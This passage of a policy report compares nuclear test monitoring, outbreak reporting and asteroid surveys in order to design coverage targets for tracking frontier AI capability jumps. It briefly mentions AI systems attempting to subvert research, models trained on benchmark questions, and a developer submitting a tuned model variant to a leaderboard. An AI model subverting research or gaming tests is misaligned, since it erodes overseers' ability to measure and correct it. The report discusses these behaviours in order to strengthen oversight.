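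The Vera C. Rubin Observatory makes the survey less dependent on NASA, but not on the United States, because two other American agencies fund the observatory. Europe has its own coordination centre and warning software, so it can check American calculations. In May 2026 that software sent its first alert of an imminent impact in almost 18 months, but the observations came from robotic telescopes run by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

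## Nuclear tests and disease outbreaks

NASA has to estimate how many asteroids exist before it can calculate what share it has found. Two other monitoring programmes have targets that do not require such an estimate. The treaty banning nuclear tests lists the monitoring stations the world should have, and a target for disease outbreaks sets how quickly officials should detect and respond to them. Progress towards these targets is easier to measure, but a programme could meet its target and still miss events.

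### A network listed in a treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, bans all nuclear explosions. It also lists 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries that are to form an International Monitoring System to detect such explosions. A preparatory commission in Vienna builds and runs the network, and is usually called the CTBTO after the organisation it is meant to become. The commission certifies stations once they meet its technical requirements. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives the network's status at the end of 2025.

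| Type of facility | Required by the treaty | Certified | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| Auxiliary seismic | 120 | 110 | 92% |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | 11 | 100% |
| Infrasound | 60 | 54 | 90% |
| Radionuclide | 80 | 73 | 91% |
| Laboratories | 16 | 14 | 88% |
| Total | 337 | 307 | 91% |

Nobody has to estimate the denominator here, so the CTBTO can raise its percentage only by certifying another facility, unless governments amend the treaty.

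The network must be ready when the treaty enters into force, which has not happened in 30 years, so the target has no fixed date. In 2025 the CTBTO certified one new station, in China. At that pace, certifying the remaining 28 would take until the 2050s, although eight of them already have their equipment installed.

A certified station may also be out of order. All 11 hydroacoustic stations are certified, but one, on Diego Garcia in the Indian Ocean, had a damaged undersea cable that the CTBTO planned to repair in 2026. In 2025 staff made 18 urgent purchases for stations that had stopped working properly or were at risk of doing so. The communications network was available 96.6 per cent of the time, short of its 99.5 per cent target, mostly because of long power cuts and maintenance at certain sites. A more useful target would be the number of stations that send good data on a given day.

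### How the stations work together

Seismic stations detect vibrations in the ground. Because the waves take longer to reach distant stations, analysts can work out where the waves started. A wave travelling at eight kilometres a second reaches a station 800 kilometres away after 100 seconds and one 1,600 kilometres away after 200. The difference between two arrival times narrows the source to a curve on the map, and more stations narrow it to a small area. Analysts also use the depth of the source and the shape of the signal to tell explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, while in most earthquakes two blocks of rock slide past each other, often far deeper than anyone can drill.

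Hydroacoustic stations detect sound in the oceans. Eleven are enough because low-frequency sound can cross an ocean through deep water. Infrasound stations detect sound waves in the air that are too low for people to hear, so they are most useful for explosions above ground.

Radionuclide stations sample the air for radioactive particles, and some also measure xenon, a gas that can seep out of an underground test even when everything else stays trapped. Only radioactive traces can show that an explosion was nuclear, because the other three technologies can show only that something exploded. Reactors and factories that make medical isotopes also release xenon, so the CTBTO has spent years measuring normal background levels.

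The stations send their data to a centre in Vienna almost immediately. A program there groups signals that probably came from the same event, and analysts check the results before publishing a bulletin. Within hours of a suspected test, governments that have signed the treaty receive its location, time, depth and magnitude, according to CTBTO (2026). If a station later picks up radioactive gas, analysts use weather models to trace the air back towards its source. The centre leaves governments to decide whether the event was a nuclear test.

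### What the network can detect

The network's designers aimed to detect explosions of about one kiloton, equivalent to 1,000 tonnes of TNT, anywhere in the world. In a statement by CTBTO (2026), Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation, put the current threshold at about 500 tonnes, or roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb's yield, and said the network had detected all six of North Korea's declared tests.

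North Korea's first nuclear test, in October 2006, was hard to monitor because its yield was below one kiloton. Seismic stations located it, and two weeks later a station at Yellowknife in Canada, about 7,500 kilometres away, detected xenon consistent with a release from the test site. The 2009 test produced a clearer seismic signal, but no station found radioactive traces from it. After the test of February 2013, a Japanese station detected xenon 55 days later. Xenon-133, one of the forms it measured, loses half its radioactivity about every five days, so less than a thousandth of the original amount would have remained by then.

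Seismic stations have been more dependable than radionuclide stations, but only radionuclide stations can establish whether an explosion was nuclear. They detected no xenon from North Korea's 2009 test, which mattered little because North Korea announced its tests. If a government denied a test, the same lack of xenon would make it possible to dispute whether the explosion was nuclear.

Six detections in six tests is also a short record. If the network had only a 61 per cent chance of detecting each such test, it would still detect six in a row about one time in 20. Earthquakes give staff far more practice at locating events, but not at recognising small nuclear explosions. The world's most recent nuclear test was North Korea's on 3 September 2017, and in January 2026 the time since then became the longest period without a test since 1945 (Lendon 2026, *Good news*). Fewer tests leave the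 CTBTO with less evidence about how well its network works.

### The alleged Chinese test

The limits of the network became a diplomatic problem in February 2026, when the United States accused China of secretly testing a nuclear weapon on 22 June 2020. Floyd said on 6 February that the network had detected nothing on that date consistent with a nuclear test. On 17 February he added that it had recorded two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart. JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026) reports both statements. According to CTBTO (2026), the events were far below the 500-tonne level, and their cause could not be determined with confidence from that data alone.

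The statements are compatible, but they leave different impressions. China's ambassador in Vienna had already cited the first to defend his government, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). But a network that cannot identify explosions below 500 tonnes would have found nothing conclusive even if China had carried out a test that small.

Christopher Yeaw, an American assistant secretary of state, put the magnitude at about 2.75, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. Seismologists often convert magnitude into yield, for explosions in hard rock, with the formula

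magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log10(yield in kilotons)

By this formula, a magnitude of 2.75 corresponds to about five tonnes of TNT, which is within the range of an ordinary mining blast. But Yeaw alleged that China had used decoupling, setting off the device in a large underground cavity so that less energy reaches the rock. In an American experiment in a salt cavity in 1966, decoupling weakened the signal about 70-fold. If China had achieved the same, the yield could have been nearly 400 tonnes. The signal could therefore have come from a small industrial blast, a sizeable nuclear test or a minor earthquake.

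Decoupling has practical limits. A larger explosion needs a larger cavity, and whoever digs it has to hide the excavated rock from satellites. Gas may also escape. A government could probably hide a small test this way, but hiding a large one would be much harder.

The treaty provides for inspections to settle such disputes, but only once it is in force. At least 30 of the 51 members of an executive council would have to approve each inspection. Inspectors could search up to 1,000 square kilometres, with no two points more than 50 kilometres apart. Floyd's locations for the two events are about 59 kilometres apart, so one inspection could not cover both unless better data moved the estimates closer together.

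The CTBTO rehearsed an inspection in Namibia in November 2026, its third large exercise of this kind after those in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014. Africanews' *La Namibie accueille un exercice international contre les essais nucléaires* (2026) reports that the exercise involved about 250 experts and 150 tonnes of equipment. Floyd told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that one group played the inspectors and another played the inspected country, and that Russian experts took part.

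### Running a treaty that is not in force

The treaty will enter into force 180 days after all 44 named countries have ratified it, and nine have not. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified. India, North Korea and Pakistan have done neither. Russia revoked its ratification in 2023, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026).

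The network can run anyway because the countries that signed in 1996 set up the preparatory commission that year and gave it a budget. They had to build the stations before the treaty took effect, and testing the stations meant operating them, so the preparatory work has become a permanent service. Its legal basis varies by country, however, because only 50 of the 89 host countries have signed an agreement or arrangement with the CTBTO about their facilities, and 42 of these are in force.

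The CTBTO's budget for 2026 is $80.6 million plus €58.7 million. The CTBTO adds these together as if a euro were worth a dollar, which gives $139.3 million, the same as in 2025. That is more than three times what NASA's asteroid observation programme had in 2025. Each country's share follows the United Nations scale, which is based mainly on national income and is adjusted here for differences in membership. The United States owes the largest share, roughly 22 per cent.

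Many countries pay late or not at all. By the end of 2025, the CTBTO had collected about 84 per cent of its dues for the year, down from about 95 per cent of the dollar portion a year earlier. If the dues matched the budget, the shortfall was about $13 million plus €10 million. The CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026) shows that by 23 August, 95 countries had paid their 2026 dues in full and 27, including China and Russia, had paid in part. The United States was on neither list. Without any American payment, the CTBTO could collect at most about 78 per cent of its 2026 dues.

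The main penalty for not paying is the loss of a vote. The United States lost its vote in May 2007, when it owed $38 million, according to The Washington Times (2007). Officials in Vienna feared that they could not finish the network and that other countries would also stop paying. The network survived, so it can evidently withstand some unpaid dues, but its equipment is older now. In 2025 the CTBTO worked on or completed 62 projects to replace or renovate equipment at certified facilities.

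Host countries must pay to run and maintain auxiliary seismic stations, which some developing countries struggle to do. The European Union, Germany, Italy and Kazakhstan help with the cost. An opinion piece from the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, argues that American taxpayers pay twice, because the Defense Department maintains the American stations while American dues support stations elsewhere. It proposes that the CTBTO pay most of the cost of the American stations. If the CTBTO did so without a larger budget, it would have less money for other countries' stations.

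### The duty to report an outbreak

Governments rely mostly on doctors, laboratories and local officials to detect new diseases, and then on other governments. There is no global network of sensors for this purpose. The International Health Regulations, which members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted in 2005, require each country to report certain public health events in its territory.

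A country must always report four diseases: smallpox, wild polio, SARS and human influenza of a new subtype. For other events, officials ask whether the effect on public health is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread to other countries, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, they must notify WHO. The national authority has 48 hours to assess an urgent report and another 24 to send the notification.

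WHO may also act on news stories, messages from doctors and other unofficial reports. It can ask the government concerned to verify them, and the government should send a first reply within 24 hours. If the government refuses WHO's help and the risk justifies it, WHO may share what it knows with other countries. WHO can't fine a government that stays silent or send inspectors without permission.

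### Measuring speed with 7-1-7

In 2021 a group of public health researchers proposed a target called 7-1-7. Health workers should detect an outbreak within seven days of its emergence and notify a public health authority within one day of detection. Officials should then complete seven early actions within another seven days, including sending investigators, confirming the disease in a laboratory, and treating patients safely. An outbreak that doubled every five days would grow eightfold in the 15 days this target allows.

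The 7-1-7 proposal responded to a weakness in existing assessments by measuring what officials did in actual outbreaks. The Joint External Evaluation, a common scoring system, checks whether a country has laboratories, trained staff and emergency plans. Like the nuclear treaty's list of stations, it measures equipment and organisation, and several countries that looked well prepared by such measures struggled with COVID-19.

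*Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) tests the target on 41 events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. Officials went back through records from 2018 to 2022 to establish when each event emerged, when someone first recorded it, when an authority heard of it and when the early response was complete. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* (Watakulsin, Jitpeera and colleagues, 2026) describes how Thailand later applied the target to far more events.

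| | Five countries, 2018–2022 | Thailand, January 2024 to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Events | 41 | 1,435 |
| Detected within 7 days | 54% | 85% |
| Notified within 1 day | 71% | 73% |
| Early response complete within 7 days | 49% | 83% |
| Met all three | 27% | 50% |

A country can do fairly well on each of the target's three parts and still fail to meet all three together. If the parts were unrelated, Thailand's results on each would mean that about 52 per cent of events met all three, close to the actual 50 per cent. The same calculation for the five countries gives about 19 per cent, below the actual 27 per cent, so events there that went well at one stage tended to go well at the others.

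Results varied widely by type of disease. Six of the 11 outbreaks of viral haemorrhagic fevers, such as Lassa fever, met the full target. None of the ten outbreaks of vaccine-preventable diseases, such as measles, met it, nor did any of the five involving contaminated food or water. Half the outbreaks of vaccine-preventable diseases took more than two weeks to detect. The most common obstacle to detection was that health workers did not suspect the disease. Most obstacles to detection arose in clinics and communities rather than in national offices, so funding only a central laboratory would leave much of the problem unaddressed.

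The five-country figures do not show how those countries perform in general. Officials chose the events, partly based on what data was available, and assessed their own work. Where the date of one of the seven actions was missing, the team used the latest date it had, which could make a response look faster than it was. Some of the researchers had also helped propose the target. Thailand's study is stronger in one respect because it covered all the recorded events that met national criteria and had usable dates, though health ministry staff still entered and checked the data.

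Neither study could include an outbreak that nobody detected. If officials in the five countries had missed another 41 outbreaks, counting those would have lowered the share detected on time from 54 per cent to 27. A speed target needs no estimate of the total because it leaves out undetected events. For a disease that is always present, emergence is dated from when cases rise above a level set in advance, so officials could improve their results by raising that level.

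In 7-1-7, "notify" means telling a public health authority that can act, usually one in the same country, so a government could meet the whole target without ever telling WHO.

The target has nevertheless led to practical improvements. Officials reviewing the late detection of a diarrhoea outbreak in a camp in northern Thailand found that aid workers had been reporting through the wrong channels, and changed the procedure. WHO has since added 7-1-7 to its work programme, and about 20 countries have joined an alliance that promotes it.

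### Money and membership

Outbreak surveillance also depends on governments that can leave or stop paying. On 20 January 2025, President Trump ordered the United States to leave WHO, and the withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026. The United States had paid 22 per cent of WHO's compulsory dues, plus large voluntary contributions. It left about $260 million in dues for 2024 and 2025 unpaid. WHO cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion and expected to lose almost a quarter of its staff by mid-2026.

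The United States stopped cooperating with WHO well before its membership ended. In January 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) told its staff to stop working with WHO immediately, and that July the government rejected a set of amendments to the International Health Regulations. The United States can still share information directly with other countries, and American scientists still publish. But WHO lost its largest funder, and other governments can no longer count on receiving American reports through WHO.

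Wastewater monitoring shows the same dependence within one country. With many viruses, infected people shed viral fragments in their stools, often before they feel ill and whether or not they see a doctor. Laboratories can measure these fragments in samples from a sewage treatment plant and follow the trend for a whole town. The method does not identify patients and works only for diseases that laboratories test for, but it does not rely on anyone's decision to report a case.

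The CDC began its national wastewater programme in September 2020 and used emergency pandemic money to expand it to more than a thousand sites. By 2025 it cost about $125 million a year. The White House's 2026 budget proposal would have reduced that to about $25 million. Congress sets the final amount, but states and cities still had to plan for a programme that might keep its laboratories and lose many of its sites. If sites close, the national trend may change simply because different towns are in the sample.

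Emergency money helped build the programme quickly but did not oblige Congress to keep funding it. The nuclear network's funding is also only weakly guaranteed, since countries can fall behind on their dues, but the network starts each year with an agreed budget and a share for every signatory to pay.

### What a state can hide

The shock from a large underground explosion crosses borders, and foreign stations will record it. Many countries receive the same data, so no single government can suppress the finding. A government that wants to hide a test has to keep the explosion small or muffle it.

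The network is weaker where it depends on stations inside the country concerned. In August 2019 an accident during a Russian weapons test released radiation near the White Sea, and several Russian radionuclide stations stopped sending data over the following days. The station operators blamed communication problems. A Russian deputy foreign minister said that sending the data was voluntary, which was true because the treaty was not in force. The accident was not a nuclear test, but a government could stop nearby stations from sending data after one. Seismic stations abroad would still record the blast, though evidence that it was nuclear might be harder to obtain.

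A government that reports on itself can hide much more. SARS appeared in southern China in November 2002, but China did not report it to WHO until February 2003. That experience helped persuade countries to adopt the 2005 regulations, which widened the duty to report and allowed WHO to use unofficial sources. The new rules helped somewhat at the start of COVID-19. WHO's office in China noticed a public statement by Wuhan's health authorities on 31 December 2019, WHO asked for details the next day, and China replied on 3 January. WHO learned of the outbreak early but could not independently check how easily the disease was spreading.

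A hidden outbreak of a contagious disease is often discovered when it crosses a border, though usually after the best time to contain it has passed. An outbreak of a disease that doesn't spread between people can stay hidden much longer. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and the true cause became official only when Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

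Governments may also hide outbreaks because reporting them can harm their own countries. South Africa reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19 to WHO on 24 November 2021, and within days Britain, the United States and others restricted travel from southern Africa. A country that expects such restrictions has a reason to wait for more evidence before reporting an outbreak, or to look less hard for that evidence. The nuclear treaty avoids part of this problem because detecting a test does not depend on the testing country admitting to it.

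Some disease monitoring now works more like the nuclear network. The CDC has tested wastewater from aircraft arriving from abroad, which can reveal a variant the country of departure has not reported, without permission from that country's health ministry. But this testing detects only what travellers carry on the routes officials choose to sample, and it cannot show where on a long journey a passenger caught the disease.

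## What a coverage target for AI could count

Asteroid surveyors count asteroids, operators of the nuclear test monitoring network count stations, and users of the 7-1-7 target count outbreaks that officials handled in time. A government setting a numeric target for AI could count models, tests, jumps in capability or days, but each choice would leave out something important.

### The cases side by side

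| Programme | What it counts | Legal force | Who pays | Source of access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid survey | Objects of 140 metres or more, against an estimated total | US law, no penalty | Mostly NASA | Open sky | About 45% by 2025; the target was 90% by 2020 |
| Nuclear test network | Certified facilities, out of 337 | Treaty not yet in force | Countries that signed | Host countries | 91% certified |
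| Outbreak reporting | Outbreaks handled within the 7-1-7 limits | Binding duty to tell WHO; 7-1-7 is voluntary | Mostly national governments | Each country's own health workers | 27% in five countries, 50% in Thailand |
| Epoch AI and METR | Models measured, no target | None | Mostly philanthropists | Public releases and developers' consent | Long series with gaps |
| AISI | Models tested, number unpublished | None | British taxpayers | Developers' consent | Published trends; missed at least one new model |
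| American testing centre | Models assessed, no target | None | US taxpayers | Developers' consent, or open weights | Detailed reports on Chinese models, then mostly silence |
| EU AI Office | Models that developers must notify | Binding, with fines | EU budget | Legal power since August 2026 | No known public list |

Lack of money was the main obstacle for the asteroid survey, because anyone can look at the sky. In AI, whoever controls a model also controls what a monitor can see, unless the weights are public or a law requires access.

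### Counting the models tested

The simplest target is the share of frontier models that a public body tests before release:

coverage = frontier models tested before release / frontier models released

Suppose developers release ten frontier models in a year and an institute tests nine of them, which gives it 90 per cent coverage. The previous record on an index like Epoch AI's was 158, and the nine tested models score between 150 and 158. The tenth model, whose developer refused access, scores 170. If the record normally rises by 15 points a year, this 12-point rise is almost ten months of progress at once. The institute would meet a 90 per cent coverage target even though it missed the year's only sudden advance.

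If the untested model were random, an institute would miss a single jump this way one year in ten. The real risk is probably higher, because companies and governments have the most reason to withhold the most capable models, as in the 2026 dispute over AISI's access.

The institute could give more capable models more weight, but the result depends on how it sets the weights. If each model's weight is its index score and the nine average 155, coverage is 1,395/1,565, or 89 per cent, hardly different from before. If the weight is the number of points by which a model beats the old record, the nine have zero weight and coverage is zero.

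Zero is a better figure for the year, but nobody can calculate it until someone has tested the missing model. Weighting models by training compute would produce a figure sooner but would undervalue efficient models, as the EU's compute threshold does. A law could instead require tests of every model that beats the record in its developer's own results, and set fines for false reports. The institute could then publish the plain percentage alongside a list of the record-breaking models it had missed.

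A plain percentage also rewards the institute for testing the releases that are quick to test. Suppose developers release 20 minor updates, which take a team one week each to test, and five major models, which take six weeks each. The team has 30 weeks. If it starts with the minor updates, it can test all of them and one major model, which is 84 per cent of releases. If it starts with the major models, it has time for only those five, or 20 per cent, but it is much more likely to see a jump in capability.

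*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, describes the same problem in benchmarks. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less informative once people make it their target. Developers can also exploit this. Meta tuned a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model for conversation and submitted it to a public leaderboard, but the version it released was substantially different. A monitor would therefore have to check that the model it tested is the one the developer released.

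### Counting the risks with a working test

A second possible target asks whether the monitor has the right tests:

coverage = risk domains with an unsaturated test / risk domains on the list

Suppose an agency lists ten domains, such as cyberattack and biological weapons, and treats a test as unsaturated if the best model scores between 10 and 90 per cent. It has such tests in eight domains, so its coverage is 80 per cent. A new model then scores above 90 per cent in three of them, and coverage falls to 50 per cent. The agency has detected a large advance, but its performance figure has got worse, and it cannot measure how large the advance was.

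The agency could protect its coverage figure by leaving difficult domains off the list or by continuing to use a test that no longer distinguishes between models. Sarma and colleagues report that on MMLU, a benchmark of expert knowledge in 57 subjects, GPT-3 scored about 43 per cent in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent in 2023, close to human experts. Many later models have scored in the high 80s. A rule with a limit of 90 per cent would still count MMLU as a working test, although MMLU can barely separate the best models.

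Developers may also have trained a model on the questions. In one experiment described in the RAND review, researchers removed answer options from MMLU questions, and GPT-4 correctly guessed the missing text 57 per cent of the time. More specialised tests also become too easy. Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated all of Anthropic's own cyber tests by early 2026, as Chan, Padarath and colleagues note in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026).

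Sarma and colleagues recommend tests with new questions every month, tasks that a program generates during the test, and secret question sets under strict control. All three need continuing funding, which an agency could use this target to plan. But the percentage would measure how much of the agency's equipment is in place, much as the share of certified stations does for the nuclear network.

### Counting the jumps in the catalogue

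A target for jumps would be closer to the programme's purpose, but nobody has a complete list of jumps. Two monitors could estimate the total by comparing their lists, as astronomers do with re-detection.

Suppose monitor A lists 20 jumps, monitor B lists 15, and 12 appear on both lists. B found 12 of A's 20, or 60 per cent. If B also found 60 per cent of all jumps, its 15 entries imply a total of 25:

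estimated total = A's jumps × B's jumps / jumps on both lists = 20 × 15 / 12 = 25

Together the monitors found 20 + 15 − 12 = 23 jumps, so the catalogue's estimated coverage is 23/25, or 92 per cent.

Epidemiologists use this method to estimate how many cases doctors fail to report. Jacquinet, Denis and colleagues (2015), in *Legionnaires’ disease*, compared two lists of cases in Wallonia, in southern Belgium. In 2012, doctors reported 29 cases and hospital laboratories recorded 40, with 26 on both lists. The estimated total was 45, with a 95 per cent range of 41 to 48, so doctors had reported about 65 per cent of cases.

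In the AI example, the same formulas, which include a correction for small numbers, give a range whose upper end is about 28 jumps. The monitors already know of 23, so their coverage could be anywhere from about 81 to 100 per cent, allowing for chance alone.

The error could be much larger if both monitors miss the same kinds of jump. Suppose they use the same tests and see only released models, and another 15 jumps occur in models that companies keep for their own staff or in skills that neither monitor tests. Neither list includes these jumps, so the estimate stays at 25. The true total is 40, and true coverage is 23/40, or 58 per cent.

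The figure can rise as monitoring gets worse. If B adopts more of A's tests, the lists may share 14 jumps instead of 12. The estimated total then falls to 20 × 15 / 14, or about 21.4. Together the monitors have found 21 jumps, two fewer than before, but their estimated coverage has risen to 98 per cent.

The Belgian researchers faced a milder form of this problem. The microbiologists who supplied the hospital list also had a legal duty to report cases, so the two lists were probably not independent. If so, the true share of cases reported was below 65 per cent. To check two lists for such a link, analysts need at least a third, according to *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*. For AI, the third list could come from developers' reports, if those reports covered internal models.

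*Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020* (Van Goethem, Van Den Bossche and colleagues, 2021) reports a better check on its estimate. Using two lists, it estimated that the national reference laboratory received samples from 85 per cent of diagnosed cases, and a separate survey of medical laboratories gave 83 per cent. Of the 121 licensed laboratories, 116 answered the survey, because it came with a quality check they had to take to qualify for health insurance payments. A government could similarly require every AI developer to report confidentially how many of its models, released or not, had beaten the record on a fixed set of tests.

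Van Goethem and colleagues list four assumptions behind the two-list method. Analysts must match cases correctly, each case must be equally easy to find, the lists must be independent, and the population must be closed, with nothing entering or leaving during the study. Belgian officials could match patients by date of birth, gender and postcode, but two AI monitors may describe the same jump with different tests and dates. If analysts failed to match two of the 12 shared jumps, the estimated total would rise from 25 to 30.

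The closed population is the hardest assumption to meet. A jump exists only in relation to a chosen trend, test and threshold, whereas an asteroid's existence and size do not depend on the survey. A slower baseline can add jumps to the list without any new model, as the calculation for o1-preview showed, and so can a better prompt. A target could be meaningful only for a fixed period, set of tests and rule for identifying jumps, and the agency would have to recalculate old figures whenever it changed any of them.

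### Counting the days until officials know

A target for speed, like 7-1-7, needs no estimate of the total:

coverage = jumps that officials learned of within 14 days / jumps in the catalogue

The difficulty is deciding when the 14 days begin. Suppose officials learn on 12 July of a jump in an invented model.

| Clock starts when | Date | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Training ends | 1 March | 133 days |
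| The company's staff begin to use the model | 1 April | 102 days |
| The company releases it | 1 July | 11 days |
| An outside test shows the jump | 10 July | 2 days |

The same jump meets the target on two of these dates and misses it badly on the other two. The gap between internal use and release is not imaginary. Anthropic's staff widely used Mythos during the later stages of its development, according to Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*

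A law could count time from when the developer's own tests show the jump, but the developer could then postpone the tests. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers report benchmark scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. This schedule would limit the delay without relying on the developer to decide what is worth reporting.

This target comes closest of the four to what officials need from an early warning. Its main flaw is that it leaves out jumps nobody notices. A monitor that recorded only the most obvious advances could score 100 per cent by reporting all of them within a day.

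### What researchers want governments to track

None of these targets would show directly whether AI systems were speeding up AI research. Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 measures for this purpose. They suggest that governments collect four of them in confidence (the first four in the table). Outsiders could start to estimate the last measure in the table from public sources.

| Measure | What a change could mean | What outsiders can see |
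|---|---|---|
| AI use in high-stakes research decisions | People are handing over important choices | Little without company reports |
| Attempts by AI systems to subvert research | Staff need to supervise the systems more closely | Incidents that the company discloses or that affect others |
| Division of computing power between activities | More internal use may mean more automated research | Rough estimates |
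| Computing's share of research spending | Computers may be replacing staff | Little without company accounts |
| Number of researchers | A fall may mean automation and less human checking | Rough estimates |

The paper recommends reading several measures together. For example, if AI systems take a larger part in important decisions while their work contains more defects, that is more worrying than either change alone.

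Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, want stronger government powers. According to the Greek news site InfoCom, they propose auditors inside the leading companies and compulsory reports on the share of research that AI does, the pace of progress, research spending and AI's part in high-stakes decisions. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jack Clark, who co-wrote the 2021 monitoring proposal, are among the authors, and both signed in a personal capacity.

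Company figures are hard to interpret without common definitions. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of the paper, reports that OpenAI's systems routinely complete research tasks that would take staff days. Yet OpenAI estimates a 35 per cent success rate on tasks that take only four to eight hours. Both could be true if "routinely" means often rather than reliably, but a government could not measure a trend with such a vague term.

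Sarma and colleagues add that more automation does not necessarily mean faster progress, because companies may need it just to maintain the current pace. A monitor should therefore record results, such as time horizons, as well as the amount of work AI does. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that many of these measures also lag behind events. Anthropic and OpenAI publish several of them, but neither has proposed a level at which it would limit automation.

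Models that companies use only internally are the largest gap. Customers, journalists and researchers examine a released model, but an internal one gets no such scrutiny, as Kwon and Casper (2026) argue in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. Staff may also use a version without the usual safeguards and keep changing it without a release that would prompt a new test.

California's SB 53 requires developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Kwon and Casper note that the state does not receive the underlying test data and has no independent way to check the summaries. California also does not register the developers the law covers, so officials may not know whose summary is missing. New York's RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025, requires developers to register themselves but not their internal models.

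Barnett proposes requiring developers to report capabilities, incidents and stocks of hardware, and legally protecting employees who report problems. Further options include resident inspectors like those at American nuclear plants. METR's weeks at Anthropic showed that visitors can learn much more from inside a company than from its public models. Without that access or a duty to report, an outside monitor could estimate spending and staffing but would probably learn of a jump in capability inside a company only after a release, a leak or an accident.

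### A catalogue entry

An entry for the invented model might look like this, if the test measured the length of cyber tasks it could complete.

| Field | Example | Reason to record it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Version 1.0, not derived from an earlier model | Shows which model the testers had |
| Dates | Trained 1 March, used internally 1 April, released 1 July, measured 10 July | Allows several measures of delay |
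| Test | Cyber tasks, third edition, questions secret | Prevents comparison across different tests |
| Elicitation | Standard scaffolding, ten runs a task, safety filters off | Lets others repeat the test |
| Result | Half of three-hour tasks; range two to four and a half hours | Shows the uncertainty |
| Previous record | One hour, on 1 January | Gives the starting point |
| Lead over trend | About seven months if length doubles every 8 months; 1½ if every 4.7 | Shows how much depends on the baseline |
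| Cheating | Two runs excluded, scores with and without them | Prevents a false jump |
| Access | Public release; developer had refused an earlier test | Explains the delay |
| Internal use | Wrote research code, worked unsupervised for up to a day | Shows possible effects on later models |
| Second test | Due by 24 July | Separates a finding from a confirmed jump |
| Alert | Minister's office told 12 July; meeting 13 July | Shows whether anyone acted |
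| Publication | Summary now, details on 1 October | Sets a limit on secrecy |
| Revisions | None | Preserves the original figures |

Charnock and colleagues suggest several more details for internal models, including how many employees have access and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. These would help an investigator, but each extra field takes time to fill in. An agency could require the first eight fields for every model it tests and the rest only for a suspected jump. It should also keep entries for models that were on trend, since analysts need them to calculate the trend.

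### Law and money

The asteroid survey began with a mandate but no extra money, and NASA missed the deadline. Auditors and legislators could still cite the figure in the mandate.

AISI has funding but no legal mandate. It produced useful data on trends within three years, but its funding could not get it access to a model that the developer withheld. Funding without a legal mandate is also easier to cut, as the proposal to shrink the American wastewater programme suggests. The American AI centre has no statute and little money, and officials were able to stop most of its publications with an instruction.

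The nuclear test network comes closest to having both a coverage target and funding. A treaty lists its stations, its budget is agreed, and most of the network is now in place, though that took 30 years. The asteroid survey also moved faster once Congress had given the new telescope both priority and more money.

These few cases suggest that an AI law should cover more than a percentage and a budget, although the tasks differ too much to prove that the combination caused the better results. The EU has legal powers and staff, but its law does not require them to run a regular series of tests. A useful mandate would specify which tests to run, how often to run them and who must provide access. It could also require the agency to publish the coverage it expects from each year's budget, so that legislators would see how cutting the money affects the target.

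### Who acts on an alert

In the Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), a former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency proposes a council on AI risks that would meet weekly. Technical leaders from the main developers would join senior intelligence and security officials to examine incidents, near misses and new capabilities, including foreign ones. The council would write a classified assessment giving the most dangerous plausible explanation of what it had examined, the evidence for and against that explanation, and what to do. One senior White House official would receive the assessment and could order more tests, call an emergency meeting or inform the president.

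The article argues that the council would need no new agency or law. The government could start it quickly, but a later president could end it just as quickly. The developers would also help judge evidence about their own models. Excluding them would be unwise because they know the models best, but officials could hear their evidence and then write the assessment without them.

Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, prefers rules agreed in advance. For example, a model that showed a certain capability would automatically face stricter access controls, independent review or suspension. Officials would review the arrangements every three or six months. Fixed rules would make it harder for a government to ignore an inconvenient result, though Xavier does not test the scheme.

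Sarma and colleagues are wary of automatic responses. They note that AI systems have already passed professional examinations and saturated difficult benchmarks without any single milestone dramatically changing policy. Officials cannot easily choose the right threshold in advance, and the right response depends on circumstances. But their review also recommends concrete triggers for reconsidering plans, such as AI systems automating more than half of AI research.

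A programme could combine these ideas by making the notice and first meeting automatic and leaving the response to judgement. NASA's asteroid procedure, for example, requires the agency to tell the White House about a threat but does not commit anyone to launching a spacecraft.

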